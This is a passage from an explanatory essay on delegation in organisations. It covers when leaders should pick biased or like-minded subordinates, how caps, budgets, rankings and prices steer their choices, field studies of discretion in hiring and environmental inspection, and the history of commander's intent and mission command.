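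These are reasons to choose a dissenter as an adviser, but not to let him decide. If the director lets the dissenter set the price, he can charge $10.70 without finding any evidence. Che and Kartik call this complacency, and in their model it outweighs the extra effort that Aghion and Tirole expected from people who control a decision. Aghion and Tirole's model has no complacency because nobody in it wants to act without information. In Che and Kartik's model, a leader who is going to delegate should therefore choose a like-minded subordinate, but she does better still by keeping the decision and appointing someone who disagrees with her slightly.

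Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, explain why an organisation can benefit when the people who carry out decisions do not share the leader's preferences. Suppose the director is fond of the chain's own brand of power tools, and a regional manager has to sell whatever she picks. A manager with the same taste will work hard for the own brand whatever the sales tests showed, so she can follow her taste. A manager who prefers the outside brand will put effort into the own brand only if he believes the evidence favoured it. Knowing this, she follows the evidence more closely, so he can take her choice of the own brand as a sign that the evidence supports it. The drawback is that he works less willingly on projects he dislikes. The arrangement is worthwhile when the leader's information matters a lot and the right choice is uncertain, but it fails when success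 depends mainly on enthusiasm.

Alfred Sloan's memoir *My Years with General Motors* describes a case that fits both sides of this argument. In the early 1920s Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, developed an engine cooled by air passing over copper fins. Pierre du Pont, then president, wanted it in production, but the managers of the car divisions doubted that it was ready. Chevrolet built 759 of the cars in 1923, sold about a hundred to the public and recalled them that summer. The managers' doubts had helped keep the ordinary water-cooled car in production, so Chevrolet still had something to sell. But Kettering thought the engine was sound and blamed its failure on the divisions' resistance. The episode alone does not show whether the managers' reluctance saved the company from a bad choice or ruined a good one.

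A leader may also want a subordinate with different goals because she cannot trust herself to keep a promise. Suppose the director wants customers to buy in December, so she promises not to cut prices in January. Once January comes and the shelves are full, she will want to cut them anyway. Customers foresee this, so they wait. If she appoints a manager who hates discounts and does not overrule him, customers have no reason to wait.

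Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. A government would like people to expect low inflation, but once they have agreed their wages, it can raise employment by letting prices rise faster than they expected. People foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. The banker's dislike of inflation should have a limit, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little for employment after a shock such as a jump in the oil price. The solution also depends on the government not overruling the banker when it is tempted to raise employment through inflation.

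Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks when a leader should choose someone who trusts his own information too much. Suppose the local evidence justifies raising a price by 20 cents, but the manager dislikes changing prices and makes only half the change he thinks the evidence justifies. If he reads the evidence as twice as strong as it is, he raises the price by the full 20 cents. His overconfidence offsets his caution, and it would do the same if the evidence justified a cut.

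Espitia's general result is that the leader wants a subordinate whose bias stays the same whatever he observes. The average squared bias is the square of the mean bias plus its variance. Choosing a subordinate for his confidence can remove the variance but not the mean, so Espitia suggests tying pay to the chosen action to deal with the mean. If a manager always wants ten cents too much, his bias has no variance, and the leader should hire someone who judges his evidence accurately. An underconfident manager suits her when he would otherwise react too strongly to his information. If she needs him to be extremely underconfident, she may as well decide herself, since he would hardly use his information.

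### Loyalty against competence in governments and armies

A subordinate's ability may itself endanger a ruler who can be overthrown. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler whose minister could betray him to an enemy. As Denisenko and colleagues summarise it, a competent minister can be more confident that his betrayal will lead to the enemy's victory, which makes his loyalty more expensive to secure. Knowledge and bias are then linked, because choosing a lower v brings a higher b. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times article by one of the two, calls this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how such regimes work but is poor for precise forecasts.

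In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) attributes the same preference to ministers' prospects after the ruler falls. An able minister can expect a job under the next regime, while a mediocre one has more to lose and so does more to keep the ruler in power.

Rulers face this trade-off to different degrees. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the deputy may try to seize power. Its three historical examples illustrate the model but do not test it. In the model, weak rulers do best with no deputy, as with Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A highly competent ruler can risk appointing a highly competent deputy because he would probably win a contest between them. Kemal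 Atatürk, for example, relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power.

The best evidence comes from armies. *The Dictator's Army*, by the political scientist Talmadge, compares how authoritarian regimes promote officers, train troops, arrange command and manage information. Regimes that fear a coup tend to do all four in ways that waste military strength. The book compares North with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran. According to a summary of the Iraqi case on the defence website War on the Rocks, Saddam Hussein's government had serious internal security problems and few external threats in 1980, and it organised its army to prevent a coup.

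Iraq is especially informative because its army improved under the same ruler. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents to show that the army fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam had changed his view of the threats he faced. In April 1988 it retook the Faw peninsula, which Iran had captured in 1986. This is good evidence that guarding against a coup had been causing Iraq to lose battles. It is weaker evidence about the choice of officers in particular, since promotion is only one of the four practices and a ruler who relaxes one is likely to relax the others.

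Elected governments also appoint people for their loyalty. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2007 that American federal programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs received lower management grades than those under career officials. Part of the gap came from the appointees' shorter tenures and lack of experience in the bureau. Anesi and Seidmann point out that appointees' lack of expertise does not prove that presidents sacrifice competence for loyalty, since a leader may prefer a less expert appointee regardless of loyalty.

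### What a copy is good for

How closely an agent must share the leader's values depends on how many kinds of decision she hands over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is about delegating to AI systems, though it begins with clients who let a financial adviser invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay. It shows that a leader willing to hand over *any* decision needs an agent with almost exactly her values, and great trust in its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, she can accept much more misalignment in return for accuracy or for reach, the range of actions open to the agent. An agent with greater reach meets different problems and opportunities from those she would meet herself, so it can be worth more to her than a perfectly aligned one that can do less, though greater reach can also count against it if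 it leads to worse problems.

A sales director who leaves a deputy in charge while she is away delegates almost any decision that might come up. She can't check his knowledge of every subject, and a bias that costs ten cents on drill bits may cost far more in a dispute with a supplier. A like-minded deputy will at least try to do what she would want.

The leader can also believe what a subordinate who wants the same as she does tells her, because he has no reason to exaggerate or hide evidence. The result is therefore the same whether he reports what he knows and she decides, or he decides himself. She can leave the urgent cases to him and take back the others whenever she likes. With the expert, she gets the loss of 0.02 only if she lets him decide.

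A copy's errors matter less when many decisions are judged by their average. Suppose customers judge the chain by its average price across a hundred products. The copy in the table is typically 20 cents out on each product, but if his errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average is typically only two cents out. The expert is more accurate on each product, but he adds ten cents every time, so his average is about ten cents too high. With n products, the loss on the average is v/n + b². The copy and the expert do equally well at three products, and the copy does better with more. His advantage shrinks if he misjudges the whole town in the same way, because his errors then point in one direction.

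Uncertainty about a candidate's aims is another disadvantage of choosing someone unlike the leader. With an expert known to have a bias of 15 cents, the director's expected loss is 0.0325, less than the 0.04 with the copy. If she knows only that his bias is equally likely to be zero or 30 cents, her expected loss rises to 0.055, although his average bias is the same. She could reduce the risk by supervising him, but at a ten-cent bias the expert's advantage over the copy is only 0.02 per decision, and supervision can easily use that up.

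The director may find it hard to tell at an interview whether a candidate shares her goals, because applicants have good reason to seem like-minded. She can try to bring a subordinate's values closer to hers after appointing him, but that takes time and has other drawbacks. The copy may in any case become the better choice as he gains experience. If a year in the town cuts his v from 0.04 to 0.02, he matches the expert on a single price and keeps his other advantages, provided she leaves him in the post long enough to learn.

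## Setting limits and giving tools that steer the choice

Suppose the sales director appoints an expert who knows the town exactly but wants prices ten cents above her informed choice. She can't change what he wants, but she can set a permitted range of prices that he may charge without asking her. She can also give him a budget to divide or a list of actions to use up, or charge him for whatever he tends to overdo. With the right tool, a biased subordinate sometimes makes exactly the choice she would have made.

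### Where to put the cap

In the problem the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1977, a leader who can't tie the subordinate's pay to the facts of each case names a set of actions, and the subordinate picks the one he likes best. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reports that Holmström proved the best set is an unbroken range when every θ is equally likely, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. The worked example makes the same assumptions. Its manager always wants to go too high, so the director only has to choose the top of the range.

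Let c be the cap. The manager wants to charge θ + b. If that is below the cap, he charges it, and her loss is b². If it is above the cap, he charges c, and her loss is (c − θ)². Moving the cap changes her loss only when it binds. She is then in effect setting one price herself, knowing only that θ lies between c − b and 1. Her best single price is the midpoint, so c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

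This cap binds whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, which happens in a fraction 2b of cases. In those cases θ lies in an interval of width 2b, with the cap at its middle. The average squared distance from the middle of an interval is its width squared divided by 12, so the average loss when the cap binds is b²/3. In the other cases the loss is still b². Her average loss is therefore (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3, or b² − 4b³/3. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) gives the same cap and loss.

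| Bias b | Best cap | Cases in which it binds | Loss with no cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10.90 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | $10.80 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | $10.70 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | $10.60 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | $10.50 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a ten-cent bias the cap saves her only 13 per cent. It doesn't change the price when the rival shop closes, because the manager then wants exactly $10.90. The cap becomes more useful as the conflict grows. Without one, handing over the decision is better than deciding alone only while the bias is below about 0.29, but the best cap raises that limit to 0.5. At 0.5 the manager charges $10.50 every time, so she does no better than if she had set the price herself.

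A price floor would not help her, because this manager never charges too little. Banning a range of middle prices would not help either. If she forbids prices between $10.40 and $10.60, a manager who wants a price in that range moves to the nearer end, going up as often as down. His prices are still ten cents too high on average, and they now also vary around that average, which raises her loss in those cases from 0.010 to 0.013.

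Gaps in the permitted range can help when the bias depends on the facts. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that an unbroken range is still best if the bias changes little with θ, but a choice between just two actions is better if the bias changes a lot. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted actions for a much wider class of conflicts and found that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

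A gap in the permitted prices can also give a subordinate more reason to gather information, which is the subject Ball and Gao study. Suppose the manager has to find out θ for himself. If he doesn't, he expects the right price to be $10.50 and charges $10.60. The director could forbid everything from just above $10.50 to just above $10.70, so that an ignorant manager's best remaining choice is $10.50. With the $10.90 cap also in place, this gap raises his gain from learning θ by about 12 per cent. If he does learn it, the gap adds less than 0.001 to the director's average loss.

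In Ball and Gao's model, the leader may prefer a slightly biased subordinate to an unbiased one. An unbiased manager who had learned nothing would charge $10.50, which is also the leader's best guess. Any gap in the permitted prices that made staying uninformed less attractive to him would push him away from that price, whereas the gap pushes the biased manager towards it.

All of this assumes that the leader keeps to her limits. Arve and Honryo ask what happens if the subordinate can bring her proof of the facts and bargain over the action. Suppose she and the manager would settle halfway between the prices they want, five cents above her informed choice. He then comes to her whenever the cap holds him far enough below the price he wants. So she lowers the cap, because each case this brings to her ends with a price five cents too high instead of ten. In the model she keeps lowering it until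 he has no range of prices left to choose from. This leaves her better off unless he bargains very hard, which at this bias means getting more than 93 per cent of the extra ten cents. But she has to hear every case, and she may have delegated to save time.

### Limits for a leader who does not know the odds

The $10.90 cap is best if every price between $10 and $11 is equally likely to be right, but a company entering a new market may have no idea how likely each price is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the leader of such a company, who judges each rule by her average loss in the state of the world where that rule does worst.

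If she must fix the permitted range in advance and the manager's bias b is at most 0.5, no range gives her a smaller worst loss than a free hand does. Any range that lets the manager respond to the facts includes some price that he would charge when it is exactly b too high, so her worst loss is at least b². The $10.90 cap never produces an error above ten cents, but having no cap guarantees the same. If the bias is above 0.5, she should set the price at $10.50 herself.

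She can improve her guarantee by drawing the limits at random. Suppose the manager wants prices 50 cents too high. With probability one third she fixes the price at $10.25, and with probability two thirds she lets him choose any price from $10.50 to $11.00. She loses more from the free choice if the right price is $10.00, and more from the fixed price if it is $11.00. Her average loss never exceeds 0.1875, compared with 0.25 under the best fixed rule.

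The best random rule always allows a default action, leaves a gap just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose ends vary. At a bias of 50 cents, the default is about $10.41, the lowest price allowed above the gap is at least $10.59, and her worst average loss is 0.166. At a bias of ten cents, the rule does almost no better than letting the manager choose freely. He and colleagues also show that the rule remains best if she knows only the largest bias the manager could have.

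The default and the gap resemble the way companies approve investments. A division carries on with routine spending until a project is strong enough to pass a review, and then gets a much larger sum to manage. Few leaders, though, would draw a manager's powers by lot. The result favours a simpler arrangement when the manager's bias is modest, because a leader who doesn't know the odds then loses very little by leaving the manager free.

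### Rules that make the bias stop mattering

A cap limits the price the manager can set, but below it he still charges ten cents too much. A leader who delegates several similar decisions can sometimes do better by restricting them as a group. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, calls a rule "aligned delegation" if it leads every subordinate whose preferences fall within a stated class to act as though he shared the leader's goals. The leader doesn't need to know which preferences in the class are his.

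Suppose four shops need 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars of advertising. The director knows that the total is 100 thousand but not how much each shop needs. The regional manager knows what each shop needs, but he wants to spend 15 thousand more than that on each. If she sets no limit, he spends 25, 35, 45 and 55 thousand. Her loss, measured as the sum of the squared errors in thousands, is 4 × 15², or 900.

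Now she fixes the total at 100 and lets him divide it. He would like to spend 160, so he has to cut 60. Because his loss grows with the square of each cut, one large cut hurts him more than several small ones adding up to the same amount, so he takes 15 from each of the four shops. That leaves 10, 20, 30 and 40, which is what she would choose if she were informed.

The size of his bias is irrelevant because he can't change total spending or total need. If a shop needs n and gets a, his loss is (a − n − 15)², which equals (a − n)² − 30(a − n) + 225. Summed over the four shops, the middle term depends only on those two totals, so he minimises his loss by minimising the sum of (a − n)², which is her loss. The same would be true if he wanted 50 more for each shop, or 5 less.

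The drawback is that the total can't be adjusted to what he knows. Suppose the shops really need 10, 20, 30 and 60, a total of 120. With 100 to spend, he gives them 5, 15, 25 and 55. Each is 5 short, so her loss is 4 × 5², or 100, which is still much less than the 900 from leaving him free. The budget is worse than leaving him free only if total need differs from 100 by more than 60. If his bias were only 2, however, her loss from leaving him free would be 16, and the budget would be worse whenever total need differed from 100 by more than 8.

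A budget therefore replaces the subordinate's bias with the leader's uncertainty about the total. That uncertainty matters less when there are many separate decisions, because high and low needs tend to cancel. In the drill-bit example, fixing the average of N independent prices gives a loss of 1/(12N) per price. With a ten-cent bias, this is a smaller loss than under the capped range when there are at least ten prices. If all the towns boom or slump together, needs don't cancel and the advantage disappears.

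Frankel finds that a budget also works when decisions come one at a time, though less well, since the manager has to spend on one shop before he knows what the next will need. With two decisions, the leader gets half of the possible gain from delegating if the manager sees both cases before deciding, and a quarter if he doesn't.

### Rankings, quotas and where each tool fails

The budget works because the manager wants the same amount extra for every shop. Suppose instead that he dislikes treating shops differently and wants to give each one an amount halfway between its need and the average of 25. He would give them 17.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5. These add up to the budget of 100, so it doesn't restrain him, and her loss is 125. Similarly, a school that requires a B average can't stop a teacher from giving every student a B.

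The director could fix the amounts as well, at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and ask the manager only to rank the shops by need. Even a manager who wants the amounts closer together prefers to give the largest to the neediest shop, so he ranks the shops honestly. Frankel shows that a ranking works for every subordinate who agrees that a higher θ calls for a higher action, however much he would like to stretch, squeeze or shift the actions. A strict grading curve is a ranking, and so is a bonus scheme that pays $50,000 to the best employee and $40,000 to the next.

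A ranking works for many more kinds of preference than a budget, but it uses less of what the subordinate knows. If one shop needs far more than the others, the manager can rank it first but can't give it more than 40. In Frankel's example, with right actions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best ranking of four cases captures 60 per cent of the possible gain and the best budget captures 75 per cent. A rule that fixes both the total and the spread of the amounts falls between the two. It lets the manager choose unusual amounts, but he can't raise them all or make them all more alike.

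When cases arrive one at a time, nobody can rank them. The leader can instead set a quota, which is a list of actions to use up. A supervisor might have one large bonus and one small one to give to two employees, and have to decide on the first employee before seeing the second. If the first has done a middling job, the leader might want him to get the small bonus in case the second is outstanding, while the supervisor might think middling work deserves the large one. They disagree even though they would agree on the order if they saw both employees together. Frankel finds that a quota is safe if both sides have squared losses, because they then compare the current case with the average of the cases to come.

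None of these tools fully corrects a manager who favours one shop. If he wants 15 extra for the first shop only, then under a budget of 100 he gives the four shops 21.25, 16.25, 26.25 and 36.25. The director's loss is about 169, somewhat better than the 225 from leaving him free, but his favouritism now also takes money from the other three shops. Under a ranking, he could move his favourite up the order. The tools work on a manager who is too generous or too cautious with every shop, and the leader needs some other protection against one who has a favourite.

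These rules allow the manager no more freedom because Frankel's leader wants protection against the worst preferences a manager might have, and some of those are extreme. If the total could vary, a manager with an enormous appetite for spending would push it as high as allowed, whatever the shops needed. This standard is cautious, and a leader who has worked with a manager for years and knows he is only slightly extravagant can reasonably allow him a little more freedom.

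### Putting the trade-off into a number

The director could also restrain spending with a price, by charging the manager for every thousand dollars he spends on advertising. If the charge adds p to his loss for each thousand, he spends n + 15 − p/2 on a shop that needs n. With p at 30, he spends n. If the shops' needs rise to 120, he spends 120, whereas the fixed budget would have held him to 100.

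But to set the charge she has to know his bias, which the budget didn't require. If he wants 20 more for each shop, not the 15 she assumed, he overspends by 5 on each and her loss is 100, the same as under the fixed budget when she misjudged the total by 20. A charge therefore suits a leader who knows her subordinate's bias but can't predict how much the work will require, and a budget suits one who can predict the requirement but doesn't know the bias.

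She also has to know how much the charge matters to him, because the same charge would leave one subordinate unmoved and overwhelm another. Frankel points out that a conscientious teacher may ignore a bonus for the sake of his students, while an apathetic one thinks of the bonus first.

A price can be useful even where there is no conflict, because a subordinate can learn from it how much of one thing the leader would give up for another. An internal carbon price is an amount that a company adds to the cost of a choice, in its own calculations, for each tonne of carbon dioxide the choice would release. Suppose a regional manager is buying a van, and the electric model costs $3,000 more over its life than the diesel but avoids 40 tonnes. At $50 a tonne, the avoided emissions are worth $2,000, so he should buy the diesel van. At $100, they are worth $4,000, so he should buy the electric one.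 If he had only been told to "take the climate seriously", he would have had to ask the director which to buy. With a carbon price, he can make the trade-off she would make, using quotes and mileage figures she never sees, much as Hayek's user of tin responds to a shortage he knows nothing about.

A notional carbon price depends on his goodwill. If the extra $3,000 comes out of his budget and the $4,000 appears nowhere in his results, he has a reason to skip the calculation or skew the mileage. The carbon price also won't help him decide how much it matters if the electric van can't complete the longest delivery round.

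Many companies put a price on capital by setting a hurdle rate, the minimum forecast return a project needs to get funding. In one practitioner's account, sponsors play down the risks of their projects, partly because running a bigger business may bring higher pay and promotion. Companies then apply the hurdle rate to forecasts that the sponsors themselves wrote.

A leader can instead use funding to steer the choice. *Beyond Delegation*, by Antić and Iaryczower, models a legislature and an agency whose policies work only as well as their funding allows. In the best arrangement, the legislature cuts the budget more for policies that go further in the agency's direction, sometimes by more than it would like once it knows the facts. The agency can still choose an ambitious policy, but it loses funding if it does.

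### Two field studies of rules against discretion

A leader can't learn from the models how biased or well informed her subordinates are. Two large field studies of people who had discretion at work seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether those people should have kept it.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) uses records from 15 firms hiring for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the employees stayed no more than 99 days, although the firms paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiting managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they liked. Locations began using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. The test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

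Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, where a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a yellow or green applicant for a red one. Managers made about 22 per cent of the exceptions open to them, and some made far more than others. Those who made the most hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6 per cent shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

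These managers had the test result as well as their own impressions, so if they had sound judgement and shared the firm's goals, departing from the test would have improved results. The poorer results therefore suggest bias or error. The researchers found no sign, among the quarter of hires with output records, that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

The study was not an experiment. The firms' records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The result still holds in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies. A more direct comparison uses applicants whom a manager passed over and the firm hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14 per cent longer than the red one, and yellows stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for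 a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer, and that estimate is imprecise. The evidence against overruling the test is therefore stronger for hiring reds than for hiring yellows. The study also doesn't show that a ban on overruling the test would improve on the choices of managers who seldom do so and may have good reasons when they do.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the law required, so its staff chose where to go. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments, describes the design in a summary also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, the researchers randomly picked 481 for extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group. The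 regulator had no say in where the extra visits went. Each of the 481 plants got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

Inspections of the chosen plants more than doubled, but the plants' compliance with the pollution rules rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. Half of the plants could expect less than one visit a year, while those the regulator thought dirtiest might get ten. In simulations with the model, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

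The two studies reach different conclusions about discretion mainly because they compare it with different rules. The hiring test contained a good deal of information about applicants, and managers who departed from it discarded some of that information. The random inspections used no information about which plants were dirty, so even a poorly informed regulator could do better. In the worked example, random inspection corresponds to setting every price at $10.50, and the hiring test corresponds to a second expert with no bias. Recruiters might look much better compared with a firm that hired by lottery, and inspectors might look worse compared with reliable pollution sensors.

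The subordinates' aims may differ too. The recruiters in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little reason to care how long those people stayed. The model of the Gujarat regulator assumes that the regulator chooses targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. The threefold advantage therefore measures the value of the regulator's information under that aim, and doesn't test whether inspectors favour particular plants. The finding about extreme violators comes from the experiment and doesn't depend on that assumption.

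A firm with a good test can follow it in most cases and still let managers make some exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues point to later theoretical work by Frankel, which finds that under some conditions the best policy is to cap the number of exceptions each manager may make. A recruiter with three exceptions a month has to save them for the applicants he feels most strongly about. The firm gains if he favours an applicant because her typing impressed him, and if he favours applicants because they support the same football team, the cap at least limits him to three such hires a month.

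## Stating the purpose and sharing the information behind it

Caps, budgets and quotas suit decisions that the leader can foresee. If the sales director caps the price of drill bits at $10.90, the regional manager knows what he may charge after a rival shop closes. The cap doesn't help him when the rival's owner rings to offer his remaining stock at half price and wants an answer by five o'clock. Knowing what the director is trying to achieve in the town, and why, would give the manager a basis for deciding. Armies call a statement of such a goal and the reasons for it the commander's intent, and they have long relied on it and argued about it.

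If a manager charges $10.90 instead of $10.80 because he mistakenly thinks the director cares only about margins, a statement of intent will help. It won't help if he charges $10.90 to earn a bigger bonus, or because he hasn't heard that head office is about to advertise low prices.

### From Prussian orders to mission command

In October 1806 Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. At Jena a Prussian division halted to form neat lines within range of French skirmishers, while the French marshal Michel Ney joined the battle without orders. Ney's leading units got so far ahead that the troops on either side had to fight their way up to relieve him. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, describes how the Prussians responded to the defeat. Armies had grown too large for one commander to direct from a hill, so reformers created a general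 staff whose officers learned to set a clear objective and leave room for initiative. The drill regulations of 1812 required skirmishers to use their own judgement, but those of 1847 largely returned to prescribed formations.

Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the general staff from 1857, was dismayed by how much paper officers produced in a war game in 1858, according to *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* (Muth, 2016). He told them that an order should contain only what the subordinate can't work out for himself. In his instructions of 1869, he added that orders from higher levels should be shorter and more general, with each level below adding whatever detail seems necessary. He expected any detailed plan to go out of date once the fighting began. He also thought that a commander who keeps stepping in takes over other people's work until he has more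 than he can do.

The 1888 regulations applied this to small units. A battalion commander was to give his companies missions and intervene only if an obvious mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. The 1906 regulations required a subordinate to depart from an order that events had made obsolete, report the change and bear full responsibility for it. They also condemned officers who let a "know-it-all" manner take the place of obedience. By then German officers were calling the practice Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics".

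According to Sonnenberger, a German officer, a subordinate in today's German army may depart from his mission only when the situation has changed fundamentally, he needs to act at once, and he cannot reach his commander. The subordinate judges whether the change is fundamental by asking whether his commander would have given him the same mission had she known how things would turn out.

American field regulations of 1905 already advised commanders to stress the objective and leave the means open. But the US military tended to centralise decisions during the 1970s, and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran suggested that commanders on the scene needed more authority. The army added commander's intent, modelled on German practice, to its main operations manual in 1982. The 1993 edition described it as a concise statement of purpose and desired result that people two levels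 down must understand. It did not mention trust between commanders and subordinates or how well commanders should know their subordinates, both of which the Germans had considered essential.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which replaced a 2012 edition, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It lists competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a clear intent as necessary conditions. How much control commanders keep depends on the situation. They are to keep tight control of an operation that depends on exact timing, such as landing troops by helicopter, and to relax it in a pursuit. The army has found mission command hard to practise in its own barracks. Officers studying at the Army War College named overly bureaucratic routines in barracks as one of the obstacles, according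 to War Room, the college's online journal.

### How far German officers practised it

Historians disagree about when the model that the Americans copied began. Muth traces it to the seventeenth century. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, follows the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, who dates it to a royal order of December 1858 that told generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. On this account, the reforms after 1806 were only groundwork. Opponents fought the idea for decades because they feared that an attack would lose its force if every junior officer conducted his own part of it. They wanted standard procedures that everyone had to follow.

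The more important disagreement is about how often officers used the freedom. Muth credits Auftragstaktik with German superiority in most small-scale fighting of the Second World War. He cites an American intelligence report on an understrength German battalion that held a position through three days of hard fighting. Its last commander was a 22-year-old lieutenant who took over because all his superiors were dead. The report is good evidence that German junior officers could step into a senior post, but not of how often they departed from orders while their superiors were alive.

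Marco Sigg, whose 2014 study Stahel summarises, looked for such departures and found few at the lower levels. In the three wartime divisions he examined, radio and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates closely. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. But senior commanders often went well beyond their orders or contradicted them, and some justified this by saying they had orders "to destroy the enemy". The three divisions mostly fought defensive battles in Russia in 1942 and 1943, so they may not represent the whole army. Stahel nevertheless concludes that there was never a golden age in which German officers thought and acted as one.

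The generals could use that excuse because almost any attack helps to destroy the enemy, so an aim that broad rules out almost nothing. A leader who wants her intent to guide a decision has to write it specifically enough to rule out some tempting choices.

### What a usable statement contains

According to the U.S. Army's manual, a commander should state the broader purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end, probably in no more than a brief paragraph. The psychologist Gary Klein lists seven things a subordinate may need to know: the purpose, a picture of the desired outcome, the planned steps, the reasons for the plan, the important decisions ahead, the outcomes to avoid and any constraints. Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent* (1997), distinguishes a commander's intent, which is her overall aim, from her intentions, which are her plan for achieving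 it. He finds that American manuals had confused the two since 1905. The intentions help a subordinate while the plan still roughly fits the situation, but he needs the intent once it no longer does.

Klein collected 97 intent statements from American units, ranging from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. *Commander's Intent Redux* (Rolls, 2025) gives the same range but a sample of 35, and adds that only 19 per cent of the statements included the purpose of the mission. Whichever count is right, many commanders left out the purpose, which a subordinate would need most.

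One brigade commander at the army's training centre in California stated his purpose, to protect the rear of a larger force, but then spent most of a long paragraph telling each unit which hill to take, which valley to block and where to drive the enemy. A unit that couldn't take its hill had failed to meet his intent and would have little idea from the paragraph what to do instead. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission really was, the brigade commander, rather annoyed, told him to take care of one task, because otherwise another unit would not get through. This unplanned answer was arguably the better statement of intent.

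The sales director could make the same mistake. Suppose she writes:

> "We will price dynamically and put the customer first while protecting our margins. Shops will match the nearest rival's price every Monday and keep drill bits within ten cents of $10.50."

The opening sentence asks for happy customers and high margins, and the manager has to guess which she would sacrifice for the other. It resembles "we will attack vigorously", which the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* gives as an example of a useless statement. The other sentence is a plan, and it fails when the rival closes and leaves nothing to match. She could write this instead:

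> "We want people who buy tools from us this year to come back next year, because most of our profit comes from regular customers. Each shop should end the year with more of them than it has now. A regular customer is worth about $30 to us, so don't raise a price if the customers you lose are worth more than the extra margin. Ask me before going above $11."

The manager expects to sell 1,000 sets of drill bits in the month after the rival closes. The owner has told him that each regular customer he wins from the rival is worth $30. Raising the price from $10.70 to $10.80 would bring in about $100 more, and he thinks it would put off two of those customers, at a cost of $60. Another ten cents would bring in a further $100 but put off five more, at a cost of $150. He therefore charges $10.80, which is her informed choice. He estimated everything but the $30 from what he knows about the town.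 The statement also helps him decide what to do about the rival's stock, since he can ask whether cheap drill bits would bring those customers into his shop.

Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, would abolish the separate paragraph on intent. His army managed without one for most of the twentieth century, and he thinks it mainly encourages officers to write more. He would put the overall purpose in the mission statement and add a purpose to each task, for example that a company will seize a crossing *in order to* let another unit through. Both sides quote Field Marshal William Slim, who left his staff to write his orders but always drafted the "intention" himself. Rolls points out that Slim's intention was what officers now call the mission statement. The two sides disagree mostly about where to put the purpose, and a company that has already been told why each task matters may not need another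 paragraph.

A leader can test whether a subordinate has understood an order by asking him to explain, in his own words, what he plans to do, since a subordinate can repeat an order without understanding it. The American manual gives an example from the Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent it six days later and explained the purpose as he understood it. All the Union armies were to act together, so he had to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or the other Union armies.

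### Whether subordinates understand it as the leader does

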